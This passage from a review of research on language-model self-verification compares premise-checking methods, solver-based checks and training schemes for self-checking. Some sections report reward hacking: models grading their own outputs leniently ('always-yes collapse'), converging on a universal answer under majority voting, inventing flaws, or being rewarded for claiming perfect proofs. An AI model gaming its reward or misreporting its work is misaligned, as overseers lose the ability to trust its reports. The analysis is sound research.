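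| Model (2024) and context | Correct steps | Steps with their own error | Steps built on an earlier error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, everything so far | 97% | 61% | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, premises only | 89% | 75% | 58% |
| GPT-4o, everything so far | 96% | 48% | 13% |
| GPT-4o, premises only | 94% | 55% | 45% |

Both models found more errors when they saw only the premises. The largest gains are in the last column, but that comparison is uneven because the baseline required the model to work out that a step inherited an error, whereas the premise method left this to a program. The gains of 14 and 7 points in the middle column better measure how much the shorter context improved the models' judgement.

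Shorter contexts also led to more false alarms. On MATH solutions that reached the right answer, accuracy fell from 99% to 92% for GPT-4o and from 91% to 51% for Llama 3.1 8B. A step can look unjustified simply because the model left out a premise.

In *Graph of Verification*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) doubt that models can reliably extract minimal premises from loosely written text. Their method represents reasoning as a directed acyclic graph, a set of statements joined by one-way links that never lead back to their starting point. It sorts the statements so that each one comes after everything it depends on, checks them in that order and stops at the first error. The unit of checking can be a single arithmetic step or a whole paragraph. The checker can be given either the direct premises or everything that has passed so far.

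One experiment tested checking in the smallest units, using a number puzzle in which neighbouring numbers in a row are added to make the next row until one number remains. Eight starting numbers require 28 additions. In about half of the puzzles, a program changed one digit of one result. Scores combine the share of correct solutions accepted with the share of faulty ones in which the model found the first error. Qwen2.5-72B scored 49.5 when it checked all the additions together and 98.1 when it checked them one by one. This shows the benefit of doing one small check at a time, but not of selecting premises, since each sum already contains the numbers needed to check it.

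To test checking on ordinary prose, Fang and colleagues used ProcessBench, a collection of mathematics solutions in which human annotators marked the first wrong step. The model checked each paragraph with all the earlier ones available. On olympiad problems, Qwen2.5-32B located the first error in 55% of faulty solutions, up from 22% when it read the whole solution at once, but it accepted 80% of correct solutions, down from 90%. On MATH problems, it located 61% of first errors, compared with 54% for the method of Mukherjee and colleagues and 33% for a single reading. Fang and colleagues took the figures for Mukherjee's method from a public reply by Mukherjee and colleagues because the code wasn't available.

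The checker in this test wasn't restricted to listed premises, so the results support checking one unit at a time more than they support isolating its premises. Ling's and Mukherjee's experiments are stronger evidence for isolation, because both compared short and full contexts while checking step by step. Isolation probably helps when a model is easily distracted and good at selecting premises, and both conditions vary between models and kinds of text.

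### Testing steps with a logic solver

In all these methods, a language model decides whether the premises support the step. *VERICOT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) instead uses Z3, a program that tests logical formulas, for that decision. A language model translates each step into a formula, and the system, VeriCoT, then proceeds as follows.

1. If the model can't translate the step, the system marks it as untranslatable.
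2. If the formula contradicts formulas that the system has already accepted, the system marks a contradiction.
3. If the formula follows from the accepted ones, the system accepts it.
4. Otherwise, the model proposes premises from the question, a source document or common sense. The system discards any that contradict the accepted formulas. If the rest make the step follow, it accepts both the premises and the step. If they don't, it marks the step as ungrounded.

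For example, one chain includes the step that Charlie, born in 2005, is at most 18 in 2023. This doesn't follow from his birth year until the model adds the common-sense premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the year of birth. Z3 can then confirm the step. The same premise would not be enough to show that he is at most 15.

Feng and colleagues tested VeriCoT with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, on three sets of questions. ProofWriter's questions are about small invented worlds with facts and rules, BioASQ's are biomedical questions about research abstracts, and SARA's are about US tax law. The last two columns of the table can be calculated from the others if we count a chain as right whenever its answer is right.

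| Questions | Accuracy of all answers | Chains verified | Accuracy of verified answers | Pass rate | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 75.8% | 45.2% | 94.1% | 56% | 89% |
| BioASQ | 81.4% | 25.3% | 84.3% | 26% | 79% |
| SARA | 80.0% | 15.2% | 87.0% | 17% | 90% |

VeriCoT is a useful filter on ProofWriter. On the other two datasets, its pass and catch rates sum to only about 1.05 and 1.07, where random rejection would give 1, so it rejects right answers at almost the same rate as wrong ones. It verified about 86 of the 340 BioASQ chains, and about 14 of these had wrong answers, compared with about 16 expected in a random selection of the same size.

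Nearly all the verified chains needed premises that the language model proposed. With premise generation switched off, the share of chains verified fell to 3.3% on ProofWriter, 2.9% on BioASQ and 0.6% on SARA.

When the model rewrote failed chains using VeriCoT's error reports, the share of verified chains rose by 8 to 15 points, but accuracy rose or fell by less than 2 points. A rewrite can pass without fixing the original problem. One BioASQ chain included the claim that certain channels in cell membranes can carry large drug molecules. It failed because other formulas limited these channels to molecules of at most 1,000 daltons (a unit of molecular mass) and put all large molecules above that limit. The rewritten chain passed, though it contains the same two formulas and again includes the claim that large molecules can pass through the channels. Its formulas are consistent only because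 they allow for the case where no large molecules exist.

### Splitting a proof into blocks

Research mathematics is often too hard to translate into formal logic. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) instead has a model rewrite the proof as modules in ordinary language. Each module states its premises, its conclusion and a proof. In block verification, the model checks each module separately, given the premises and conclusions of any other modules that its proof uses, and assumes those modules are correct. A further model call considers all the objections and gives a verdict. The whole process can run several times, and a rejection in any run is enough to reject the proof.

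In one olympiad solution, an early result showed that a set couldn't contain both a number and its negative. A later lemma wrongly took this to mean that all the nonzero numbers in the set had the same sign, since the set could contain 1 and −2. The block check compared the two statements and found the gap.

The baseline was the same model reading the original proof in one go. On 200 competition proofs written by AI models, GPT-5.4 mini found about 90% of the wrong steps over eight runs with either method, but block verification wrongly flagged 28% fewer correct steps per proof. On 100 research papers with errors that their authors later corrected, block verification found more of the known errors than the baseline, although both missed roughly 40%.

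The most demanding test used 16 AI-written proofs of research problems, in which expert referees had found 24 errors. In a single run, GPT-5.5 found 66% of these errors with block verification and 54% without it, with almost the same precision. The difference is about three errors, which is only weak evidence. On the competition proofs, the rewritten version also beat the baseline when the model graded it in one call, so some of the benefit comes from stating the premises and conclusions clearly, before any separate checking.

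### Why the graph contains no cycle

Fang and colleagues argue that an acyclic graph removes circular dependencies, and Barkallah and colleagues require one "so that there is no circular argument". This requirement is important for modules. If Lemma 1 and Lemma 2 use each other, each can pass its own check because the checker assumes the other is correct, so only the ban on cycles excludes the pair.

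In a numbered chain of steps, however, the ban has no effect. Each step may cite only the question or earlier lines, so the citations can never form a cycle, whether the argument is good or bad. In the isosceles proof, line 5 rests on line 4, and line 4 rests on line 3. Lines 3 and 5 both contain the claim that the base angles are equal, but the graph treats them as separate statements. A cycle would appear only if the checker recognized them as the same claim and merged them.

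The circularity instead appears as an unsupported premise in line 3. A checker that required support for every statement would catch it, but these methods all make exceptions, because ordinary reasoning depends on many unstated facts. Natural Program allows common knowledge, such as the fact that November has 30 days. Graph of Verification checks statements that have no premises against the problem or "established knowledge". Pseudo-Formalization lets a proof cite existing results. The equality of the base angles is a standard theorem, so a checker following any of these rules can accept line 3.

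Requiring a citation doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose the model cites line 1, which states that the triangle is isosceles, as support for line 3. The base angles' equality does follow from line 1, because that is the theorem, so a checker that can draw on the theorem will approve the step. The method of Mukherjee and colleagues is even more lenient, since it tests only whether line 3 contains a mathematical error or contradicts its premises, and line 3 does neither.

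Natural Program numbers the question along with the facts and requires the final step to cite it, which creates a further risk in proof problems. In the isosceles problem, the question would state that the base angles are equal, and the model could wrongly cite that line as support. The rainfall example doesn't have this risk because its question makes no claim.

Pseudo-Formalization has a better chance of exposing the fault because each module states its conclusion separately from its premises. The result depends on where the rewriting model puts the assumed equality. If the model leaves the equality inside the proof, the checker can detect an unproved claim identical to the conclusion. If the model moves it into the premises, the module becomes a valid proof that an isosceles triangle with equal base angles has equal base angles, and the block check should accept it. For the 16 research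 proofs, Barkallah and colleagues added a step that compares the rewritten theorem with the original problem, and this step should reject the altered theorem.

A check that banned all knowledge not given in the question would reject line 3, but also line 4, which uses an unstated congruence rule. A list of permitted premises could include the congruence rule and exclude the base-angle theorem. Proof assistants work from explicit foundations of this kind, but none of the methods above requires such a list.

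### When the model supplies the missing premise

VeriCoT is the best test of whether a premise check can stop a circular argument, because it records every premise and uses a solver to test the logic. Suppose it reaches line 3 of the isosceles proof with no geometry among its accepted formulas. The solver finds that the third equality doesn't follow, so the language model looks for a premise to support it. The obvious candidate is that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal. This premise contradicts nothing and makes line 3 follow, so the system accepts it. The remaining lines should pass once the model supplies the congruence rule.

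This happens in an example from Feng and colleagues. Alice paid Bob for agricultural labour, and the question is whether a section of the tax code applies to his employment. The only information about the section in the reference text is that it applies to agricultural labour. One reasoning step is that the section covers all such labour, which the model translates into a formula meaning "anyone who performs agricultural labour is covered". To support this step, the model proposes a premise with the same formula and labels it common sense.

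The first version of this chain failed because another step contained the word "might", which the model couldn't translate. The rewritten chain dropped that step, kept the common-sense premise and passed. The harm here is small because the reference text comes close to stating the premise. But a legal argument should establish whether the section has exceptions, and the system instead accepted the answer as a premise.

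VeriCoT has four checks that might stop a circular premise. The last two use a language model as the judge and are optional.

| Check | What it stops | Effect on a circular premise |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Premises that contradict accepted formulas | Passes unless the claim contradicts something |
| Entailment | Premises too weak to support the step | Always passes, because every claim implies itself |
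| Support in the source | Premises that the document doesn't support | Fails if the model attributes the claim to a document that doesn't support it |
| Acceptability as common sense | Implausible premises, such as a purple sky | Passes if the claim is widely accepted |

A circular premise therefore has the best chance of passing when the model labels it common sense and the claim is true. Feng and colleagues also found that 77 to 81% of common-sense premises were necessary for their steps. Checking for necessity wouldn't expose a circular premise, because the step has no other support and the premise would count as necessary.

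The checks work better when general knowledge is of no use. In one ProofWriter world, a mouse eats a tiger. A step correctly used this fact but added that no other animal eats anything. VeriCoT marked the step as ungrounded because the given facts don't support that claim and common sense is little help in such a world. VeriCoT also lists its premises with their labels, so a person can notice if one of them is the theorem to be proved.

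VeriCoT's algorithm doesn't test whether a common-sense premise alone implies the step or the final conclusion, but the solver could. If the translation was accurate, this test would flag the tax premise and the base-angle theorem, even if the wording differed. It would not flag the premise about Charlie's age, which is useless without his birth year. It would also flag honest answers that rest on a single known fact, so it would suit only tasks that call for an argument.

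Wang, Miltner and Chen (2026), in *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs*, instead measure how much of an argument a model assumes. They asked five 2026 models to prove that pairs of programs behave identically. A model may leave a claim unproved if it records the claim as an assumption, which a solver then tests. On 146 tasks, the checker accepted the final proofs of both GPT-6.1-Sol and GPT-6-Luna. Assumptions covered 6.6% of the program statements in GPT-6.1-Sol's proofs and 76.6% in GPT-6-Luna's. The rules would apparently accept a proof that assumed its whole goal if the solver confirmed it, but the recorded assumptions would show that the model had derived nothing.

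Wang and colleagues also had the models judge individual claims from their own proofs. The models accepted 27 of the 411 claims that the solver had refuted, so they caught about 93%. This is far higher than the rates for the older models above, but judging a single claim is easier than finding an error in a long solution.

### Checking only the most obvious part

A list of premises helps little if the checker looks at only some of them. *When Verification Fails* (Liu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) argues that models often take this shortcut. A claim usually contains several assertions, which the paper calls constraints. In salient-constraint checking, a model tests the constraint that the evidence addresses most directly and accepts the whole claim if that part holds. Most benchmarks can't detect this because their false claims contain one conspicuous error, such as a changed number.

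The researchers therefore wrote false claims that got the individual facts right but drew a wrong conclusion from several of them. They wrote about 200 such claims each for clinical trial reports, scientific tables and charts. In all three areas, all eight commercial models rejected these claims less often than ordinary false claims. The rejection rate fell by 2 to 5 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and by 13 to 27 for Gemini 3.0 Flash.

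The models may have considered the less obvious constraints and failed to work out whether they held, rather than neglecting them. Giving the models a list of the relevant facts didn't consistently help, but explaining how the facts fitted together did.

Liu and colleagues also tried two stricter prompts on Gemini 3.0 Flash. In one, they told the model to accept a claim only if the evidence supported every part of it. In the other, they also had it list the parts first. Both prompts led the model to reject more of the false claims, but also more of the true ones. Listing the parts resembles listing premises, so this result suggests that a more explicit procedure is not enough to make a model a better judge.

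To test self-checking directly, they then had GPT-4o-mini, a model from 2024, judge its own answers to 200 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, and 200 from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. A stronger model assessed the verdicts. It counted a rejection as valid only if the answer was wrong and GPT-4o-mini had identified the actual error. The overall score in the table combines valid rejections with valid acceptances, on a scale from 0 to 1.

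| Prompt for the self-check | AIME: overall score | AIME: correct rejections that identified the error | GPQA: overall score | GPQA: correct rejections that identified the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept unless something contradicts the answer | 0.24 | 23% | 0.17 | 21% |
| Ordinary prompt | 0.29 | 26% | 0.22 | 25% |
| Accept only if every part has support | 0.35 | 29% | 0.26 | 27% |

The strict prompt improved both measures on both sets, but more than 70% of the correct rejections still didn't identify the actual error. The experiment doesn't show that salient-constraint checking caused these failures, because it varied only how strict the model was told to be.

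A checker could take this shortcut on the isosceles proof. Only the third equality in line 3 is unjustified, so a language model that checks only the first two will miss it. VeriCoT's solver tests every part of a formula, so it would find that the third equality lacks support, but VeriCoT's language model would then supply the missing premise.

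## The case for training models to check themselves

Some researchers attribute weak self-checks to a lack of training. Reinforcement learning makes a model's higher-scoring attempts more likely, and in mathematics the score, or reward, has usually depended only on the final answer. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) observe in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that this approach doesn't teach models to judge proofs, and that such models often accept proofs with obvious flaws. On this view, training could improve on the low catch rates of older models. Researchers have tried to do this by training models on labels for individual steps, by rewarding correct verdicts, and by also rewarding sound reasons for those verdicts.

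### Learning when to change an answer

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) describe an early success, SCoRe, in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*. Before this training, they had Gemini 1.5 Flash answer problems from the MATH benchmark, then told it there might be an error and asked it to answer again. Accuracy fell from 52.6% to 41.4%. The model corrected a wrong answer on 4.6% of the problems and changed a right answer to a wrong one on 15.8%.

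Training the model to imitate corrections barely helped. After training on pairs of wrong and right answers, its second answers scored only 1.8 points higher than its first. When the researchers added examples in which a right answer stays right, the model no longer corrected any wrong answers or spoiled any right ones. It also learned to fix the mistakes in the examples better than its own later mistakes.

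Ordinary reinforcement learning improved the model's first and second answers, but it did not increase how much the second improved on the first. A model that gives its best answer immediately and then repeats it can earn the same reward as one that learns to correct itself.

SCoRe discourages the model from simply repeating its first answer, using two stages of training. The first stage rewards only the second answer, while a penalty keeps the first answers close to those of the original model so that there are still mistakes to fix. The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus of α(r₂ − r₁), where r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The bonus is α when the model corrects a wrong answer and −α when it changes a right answer to a wrong one.

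After this training, accuracy on MATH rose by 4.4 points between the first and second answers, from 60.0% to 64.4%, whereas the original model's accuracy fell by 11.2 points. Of this 15.6-point improvement, 14.4 points came from spoiling fewer right answers and only 1.2 from fixing more wrong ones. The evidence that training helps models fix mistakes is stronger in programming. On the HumanEval benchmark, Gemini 1.0 Pro fixed 15.2% of the problems on its second attempt after training, up from 7.9% before.

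The bonus could teach a model to get its first answer wrong. Two right answers earn a total reward of 2, while a wrong answer followed by a right one earns 1 + α, and Kumar and colleagues recommend an α above 1. The results show little sign of this effect, since first-answer accuracy rose by 7.4 points on MATH and fell by only 1.3 on HumanEval.

### Labels for each step

SCoRe's reward doesn't indicate where a solution went wrong. Process reward models address this by scoring every step. Discriminative ones output a number directly, while generative ones write out their reasoning about the step before scoring it.

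The step labels for training a model to check itself can come from human annotators or from rollouts, in which a model completes the solution several times from a given step. The step counts as right if at least one completion reaches the known answer. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *SAPO*, calculate that labelling 10,000 problems this way, with ten solutions of eight steps each, takes 800,000 rollouts. Their method runs rollouts only around the step where the verifier's score drops most. In their experiments with models of 0.5 to 2 billion parameters, a verifier trained without step labels fell further behind the solver with each round.

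Rollouts are a poor way to label circular arguments, because a step counts as correct if it leads to the right conclusion. Line 3 of the faulty isosceles proof leads to that conclusion, so it would count as correct. A wrong step can also count as correct if the model recovers from it later.

In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) used human labels instead. They first prompted open reasoning models from 2024 and 2025 to check solutions without extra training. Some models solved the problem afresh rather than judging the given solution, and others ran out of space while trying one way of checking after another. To correct this, they sampled checks from QwQ-32B-Preview and kept 1,000 in which the verdict on every step matched the human label. They then fine-tuned the models on these checks to produce a verifier called ThinkPRM.

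The next table shows the results on olympiad problems from ProcessBench. The score balances missed errors against false alarms, and random guessing gets 39.

| Model | Score before | Unusable outputs before | Score after | Unusable outputs after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 5 | 51% | 76 | 1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 45 | 18% | 73 | 1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 73 | 13% | 87 | 2% |
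| QwQ-32B-Preview | 51 | 8% | 73 | 15% |

The smallest model started far below chance, so much of its improvement came from learning to give a verdict at all. This can't explain QwQ's gain, because a larger share of QwQ's outputs were unusable after training. But QwQ scored 65 without training when prompted to find the first wrong step, so a better prompt could have produced about two thirds of its gain.

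The step labels were valuable. In a larger experiment with the 1.5B model, Khalifa and colleagues trained one verifier on 65,000 checks that were right about every step and another on 128,000 selected only for the right overall verdict. The first verifier was clearly better, probably because the larger set included checks that reached the right verdict for bad reasons.

### Rewarding the right verdict

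Step labels are expensive, but a program can easily tell whether a verdict on a final answer is right. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, used this as the only reward. In each round of training:

1. The model answers each problem eight times, and a program compares the answers with a reference.
2. The researchers discard malformed answers and problems that the model never solves.
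3. They select equal numbers of right and wrong answers, spread across many problems.
4. The model judges these answers and earns a reward when its verdict matches the program's.

The balance in the third stage prevents a model that gets most problems right from earning a high reward by accepting everything.

The researchers trained three Qwen2.5 models from 2024 either to solve problems or to judge answers. They measured judging on solutions written by another model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Solving accuracy is the average over six mathematics benchmarks.

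| Qwen2.5 model | Judging: untrained | Judging: trained to solve | Judging: trained to judge | Solving: trained to solve | Solving: trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% | 20.2% | 21.7% |
| 3B | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% | 28.5% | 29.5% |
| 7B | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% | 38.9% | 38.4% |

Chen, Wang and colleagues conclude that learning to judge helps a model solve problems, but that learning to solve problems doesn't teach it to judge. The second conclusion holds for the two smaller models. The 7B model, however, learned to judge almost as well from learning to solve problems as from direct training.

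The second half has better support. Models trained only as judges solved about as many problems as models trained as solvers, and the judge-trained 7B model used a quarter as many tokens as its solver-trained counterpart. It did worse on one hard benchmark, AIME 2025, scoring 11.7% against the solver-trained model's 18.1%. Alternating between the two tasks during training gave the 7B model its best average, 40.3%.

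A further experiment tested whether the training helped models notice errors in the middle of a chain of reasoning. GPT-4.1 rewrote the openings of solutions to 1,545 problems to include mistakes, and each model continued from there. The model trained on judging reached the right answer much more often than the untrained one, while the models trained on solving improved only slightly. This shows that the model can recover from a bad start, though a model could also succeed by ignoring the opening and solving the problem again. Because GPT-4.1 wrote the mistakes, the test also doesn't measure how readily a model catches its own.

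### Small models and the effect of reinforcement learning

In *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning*, Yu, Xia and colleagues (2025) studied self-checking without the complications of natural language. They trained very small models, with 1, 4 or 16 million parameters, to multiply whole numbers and solve Sudoku puzzles. Each model labeled every step right or wrong as it went, and retried the steps it labeled wrong.

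Their theorem covers a problem that takes n steps, where each step is right with probability μ and one wrong step ruins the answer. Without checking, accuracy is μⁿ. With unlimited retries, checking improves accuracy if and only if the pass rate and the catch rate on steps sum to more than 1, the same condition as for whole answers. Accuracy then becomes qⁿ, where q is the accuracy of a single accepted step, given by the retry formula, so a small improvement in each step compounds. If a problem takes ten steps and each is right 90% of the time, accuracy is 35% without checking. If the check accepts 95% of right steps, a catch rate of 20% raises accuracy to 41%, and one of 60% raises it to 63%.

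The experiments partly agree with the theorem. On six- to eight-digit multiplication, checking raised the 16M model's accuracy from 65.2% to 76.7% but lowered the 1M model's from 52.7% to 44.6%. The 1M model rejected 37.6% of correct steps and accepted 3.8% of wrong ones, so the theorem predicts an improvement. But the theorem, like the retry formula, assumes unlimited, independent retries, and the model had a limited number of steps.

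In Sudoku, a wrong entry eventually causes a visible conflict, so going back several steps can help. On the harder puzzles within its training range, one version of the 16M model solved 46.9% without checking, 57.9% when it could retry single steps and 70.7% when it could also backtrack. After reinforcement learning it reached 72.2%, compared with 52.8% for OpenAI's o3-mini, a general model from 2025. But the small models didn't learn a general method. None exceeded 10% on multiplication with nine or ten digits, which was outside their training range.

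As in the Qwen experiments, learning to judge also helped with solving. The 4M model's accuracy on the six-to-eight-digit problems rose from 37.3% to 56.9% after it learned to label steps, even with checking switched off. The 16M model didn't benefit in this way.

The researchers then applied reinforcement learning with a reward for right final answers. The table shows its effect on the same multiplication problems.

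| Model | Pass rate on steps | Catch rate on steps | Accuracy without checking | Accuracy with checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4M, before | 76.4% | 97.6% | 56.9% | 62.2% |
| 4M, after | 98.2% | 44.5% | 73.6% | 77.0% |
| 16M, before | 86.1% | 98.6% | 65.2% | 76.7% |
| 16M, after | 98.9% | 90.7% | 75.2% | 81.1% |

Both models became better solvers and more lenient checkers, and checking contributed less to their accuracy than before. Yu and colleagues explain that false alarms use up the limited number of steps, so accepting more steps increases the reward. In 20 of the 25 cases where false rejections fell by more than five points, acceptance of wrong steps rose. The trade-off was slightly favourable for the 16M model, where the sum of the two rates rose from 1.85 to 1.90, but for the 4M model the sum fell from 1.74 to 1.43. Final-answer accuracy can therefore rise while self-checking gets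 worse.

### Rewarding sound reasons as well

DeepSeekMath-V2 is a model for writing mathematical proofs, which often have no final answer to check. Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 competition problems and had mathematicians score a sample of model-written proofs. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a generally sound one with minor errors or omissions got 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one got 0. They then trained a verifier to analyze each proof in writing and score it. The verifier's reward was 1 minus the absolute difference between its score and the mathematician's.

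This reward has a loophole, because a verifier can give a flawed proof the right score and invent the flaw. Experts therefore also scored a set of the verifier's analyses, and the researchers used these scores to train a meta-verifier, which judges whether the reported problems exist and justify the score. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The average rating of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the proof scores. The rise is weaker evidence of better analyses than it seems, because the ratings came from the same meta-verifier used in training.

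The proof-writing model had the same weakness as other self-checkers. When it wrote a proof and assessed it in one response, it tended to claim success even when the verifier easily found flaws. Shao and colleagues therefore trained it with this reward, provided that the response had the required format:

reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × (1 − |self-score − proof score|) × quality of the self-assessment

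The verifier supplies the proof score and also rates the quality of the self-assessment. If that quality is perfect, the rewards are as follows.

| Verifier's score for the proof | Reward if the model claims a perfect proof | Reward if it gives the verifier's score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The model earns a higher reward for reporting a flaw in its proof than for leaving it unreported, and an even higher reward for finding and fixing it. But the reward measures honesty by agreement with the verifier, so if the verifier misses a flaw, the model earns the full reward for reporting that the proof is perfect.

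In the main test, the final model wrote and checked the proofs. It started with 64 proofs per problem, checked each one 64 times, and revised the best ones for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 checks. Human experts then graded the results. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. These grades are strong evidence that a trained self-check can guide difficult work. They don't isolate the effect of the honesty reward, because Shao and colleagues don't report results for a model trained without it.

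The scoring rules are also stricter about circular arguments than the premise-checking methods, which let a proof cite existing results. Under these rules, a proof that cites a published result must also prove it. Applied strictly, this requirement would reject line 3 of the isosceles proof even if the proof cited the base-angle theorem. But the rules don't specify which textbook facts a proof may assume, and Shao and colleagues don't report separate results for circular proofs.

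### When a model supplies its own reward

If a separate, fixed verifier supplies the reward, a solver can increase its reward only by producing answers that the verifier scores higher. A model that judges its own answers can also increase its reward by grading more leniently.

In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) trained a model to follow written instructions, using its own judgments as the reward. They turned each instruction into a checklist, such as using exactly three bullet points and mentioning Paris. The model wrote a response, judged it against every item, and was rewarded for the share of items it approved. By step 400, its measured reward had risen, but its accuracy on IFEval, a benchmark that tests instructions with fixed rules, had fallen from 73.9% to 55.1%. The researchers call this always-yes collapse. They reduced it by mixing in examples with known labels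 and penalizing the model for approving items the response had failed.

Rewarding agreement among several attempts is no safer. In majority-vote training, a model answers a problem many times and is rewarded for matching the most common answer. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example in which the 2024 model Qwen2.5-3B answered science questions. The model calculated that a sugar solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to a question about a spinning wheel. Since all its attempts agreed, it received the full reward. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) explains that training can favour a universal answer because a change that moves every answer in the same direction increases agreement on all problems at once, while learning to solve one problem increases it only on that problem.

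Majority voting can still work well at first. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, describes a case in which only 37% of the majority answers were right but 92% of the rewards were correct. When the majority is wrong, most other wrong answers differ from it, so they correctly earn no reward. This protection disappears as the attempts become more alike. In another run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps while the measured reward kept rising.

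A verifier can also learn to find errors that don't exist. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) cites an experiment in which a model was rewarded for correctly judging statements true or false, as part of training it not to flatter users. The share of true statements that it called false rose from 38.5% to 51.5%. In another experiment, models trained on debugging with unit tests as the only reward learned to report bugs in correct code. DeepSeekMath-V2's meta-verifier guards against such invented faults, provided its own judgements are sound.

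### What anchors the reward

Most of the successful methods compare the model's answers or verdicts with something the model didn't produce. This outside reference determines which errors the model can learn to catch, as the table shows.

| Method | What anchors the reward or training data | Can it penalize a circular argument with a true conclusion? |
|---|---|---|
| SCoRe, from Kumar and colleagues | Known answers and program tests | No, it ignores the reasoning |
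| Judging-only training, from Chen, Wang and colleagues | Known answers | No, it counts the argument's answer as right |
| ThinkPRM, from Khalifa and colleagues | Human labels for each step | Only if annotators mark the assumed step as wrong |
| DeepSeekMath-V2, from Shao and colleagues | Expert scores for proofs and analyses | Yes, if the verifier notices the assumption |
| Majority voting | The model's most common answer | No, if most attempts reach the same conclusion |

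A small amount of outside evidence may be enough to prevent collapse. *Checking the Checkers* reports that known answers for 20% of the problems prevented it when researchers chose those problems deliberately, but not when they chose them at random. *JURY-RL* (2026) selects an answer by vote and uses a formal proof to confirm it. In one comparison described in the review, training with a proof check of this kind gave an average score of 35.40, compared with 35.56 for training on known answers.

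DeepSeekMath-V2, by contrast, relied less on experts as training went on. In the last two rounds, an automatic procedure replaced human scoring. The verifier analysed each new proof several times, and further model calls checked the problems it reported. If enough of the analyses with the lowest score were confirmed, the proof received that score. If no analysis found a genuine problem, the proof received a perfect score of 1. Shao and colleagues say that the automatic scores agreed well with expert judgement in spot checks, and the competition grades also suggest that the verifier remained reliable. But repeated checks catch only flaws that the verifier sometimes notices. If it always accepts a certain kind of circular argument, the procedure gives those proofs a 1 and trains the next verifier to accept them too.

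## The sceptical case: most self-checks confirm

Sceptics hold that a language model rarely adds anything by checking its own reasoning. They attribute many reported gains to other causes, such as a clearer prompt, more attempts, or the use of an answer key to stop the process once the model's answer is correct. The earlier evidence, from 2023 and 2024, comes from experiments that prompted general-purpose models to review their answers. More recent studies examine models trained to reason at length, which re-check their work unprompted.

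### Gains that depended on an answer key

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) repeated experiments in which self-correction had seemed to work. The model answered a question, reviewed its answer and answered again, for up to two rounds. In the original experiments, a program compared each answer with the correct one and stopped the process as soon as they matched, so the model could not replace a right answer with a wrong one. Huang and colleagues ran the procedure with and without that program.

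| Model (2023) and questions | First answer | Self-correction with the key | Self-correction without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K word problems | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K word problems | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

Even the gains made with the answer key may have little to do with reflection. The common-sense questions have five options, so a model told that its first choice is wrong can work by elimination. Two different random guesses among the other four options would correct half of GPT-3.5's wrong answers on average and raise its accuracy to about 88%.

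How much accuracy models lose when they check their answers without an answer key depends partly on the wording of the instruction. GPT-3.5 was told to "find problems with your answer", which implies that there are some. When GPT-4 Turbo was told only to verify whether its answer was correct, its accuracy on 200 word problems fell from 91.5% to 91.0%, a difference of one problem. But none of the three wordings tested on GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2 improved accuracy.

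Huang and colleagues also reinterpreted Self-Refine's success at writing text that includes 20 to 30 given concepts. The original prompt didn't clearly require all the concepts, but the feedback prompt required the model to identify the missing ones. With the original prompt, GPT-3.5 covered 61.1% of the concepts after self-correction. With the full requirement in the first prompt, it covered 81.8% before self-correction and 75.1% after.

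Three copies of GPT-3.5 that criticized one another's answers over two rounds answered 83.0% of GSM8K problems correctly, compared with 76.7% for a single answer. But this took nine responses per problem, and a simple vote among nine independent answers reached 88.2%.

### Finding an error and repairing it

Self-correction can fail because the model doesn't notice an error or because it can't fix one. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023), Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues tested the two abilities separately. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions that Google's PaLM 2 generated for five kinds of puzzle, such as sorting words alphabetically and tracking objects as people swap them. For four of the five, human annotators marked the first wrong step and agreed almost perfectly. The fifth, a bracket-matching task, was regular enough for a program to label most of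 the solutions.

Five models then had to name the first wrong step or report that there was none. GPT-4 did best, with 53% accuracy when it judged one step at a time. PaLM 2's results are the most relevant here because it was checking its own work. When it read each solution as a whole, it passed 84 to 100% of the flawless solutions, depending on the puzzle, but located the first mistake in at most 6% of the flawed ones. When it reasoned about every step separately, it located 11 to 57% of the mistakes but passed only 19 to 50% of the flawless solutions. The figures for locating mistakes understate how often PaLM 2 detected one, because naming any step other than the first mistake counted as a failure.

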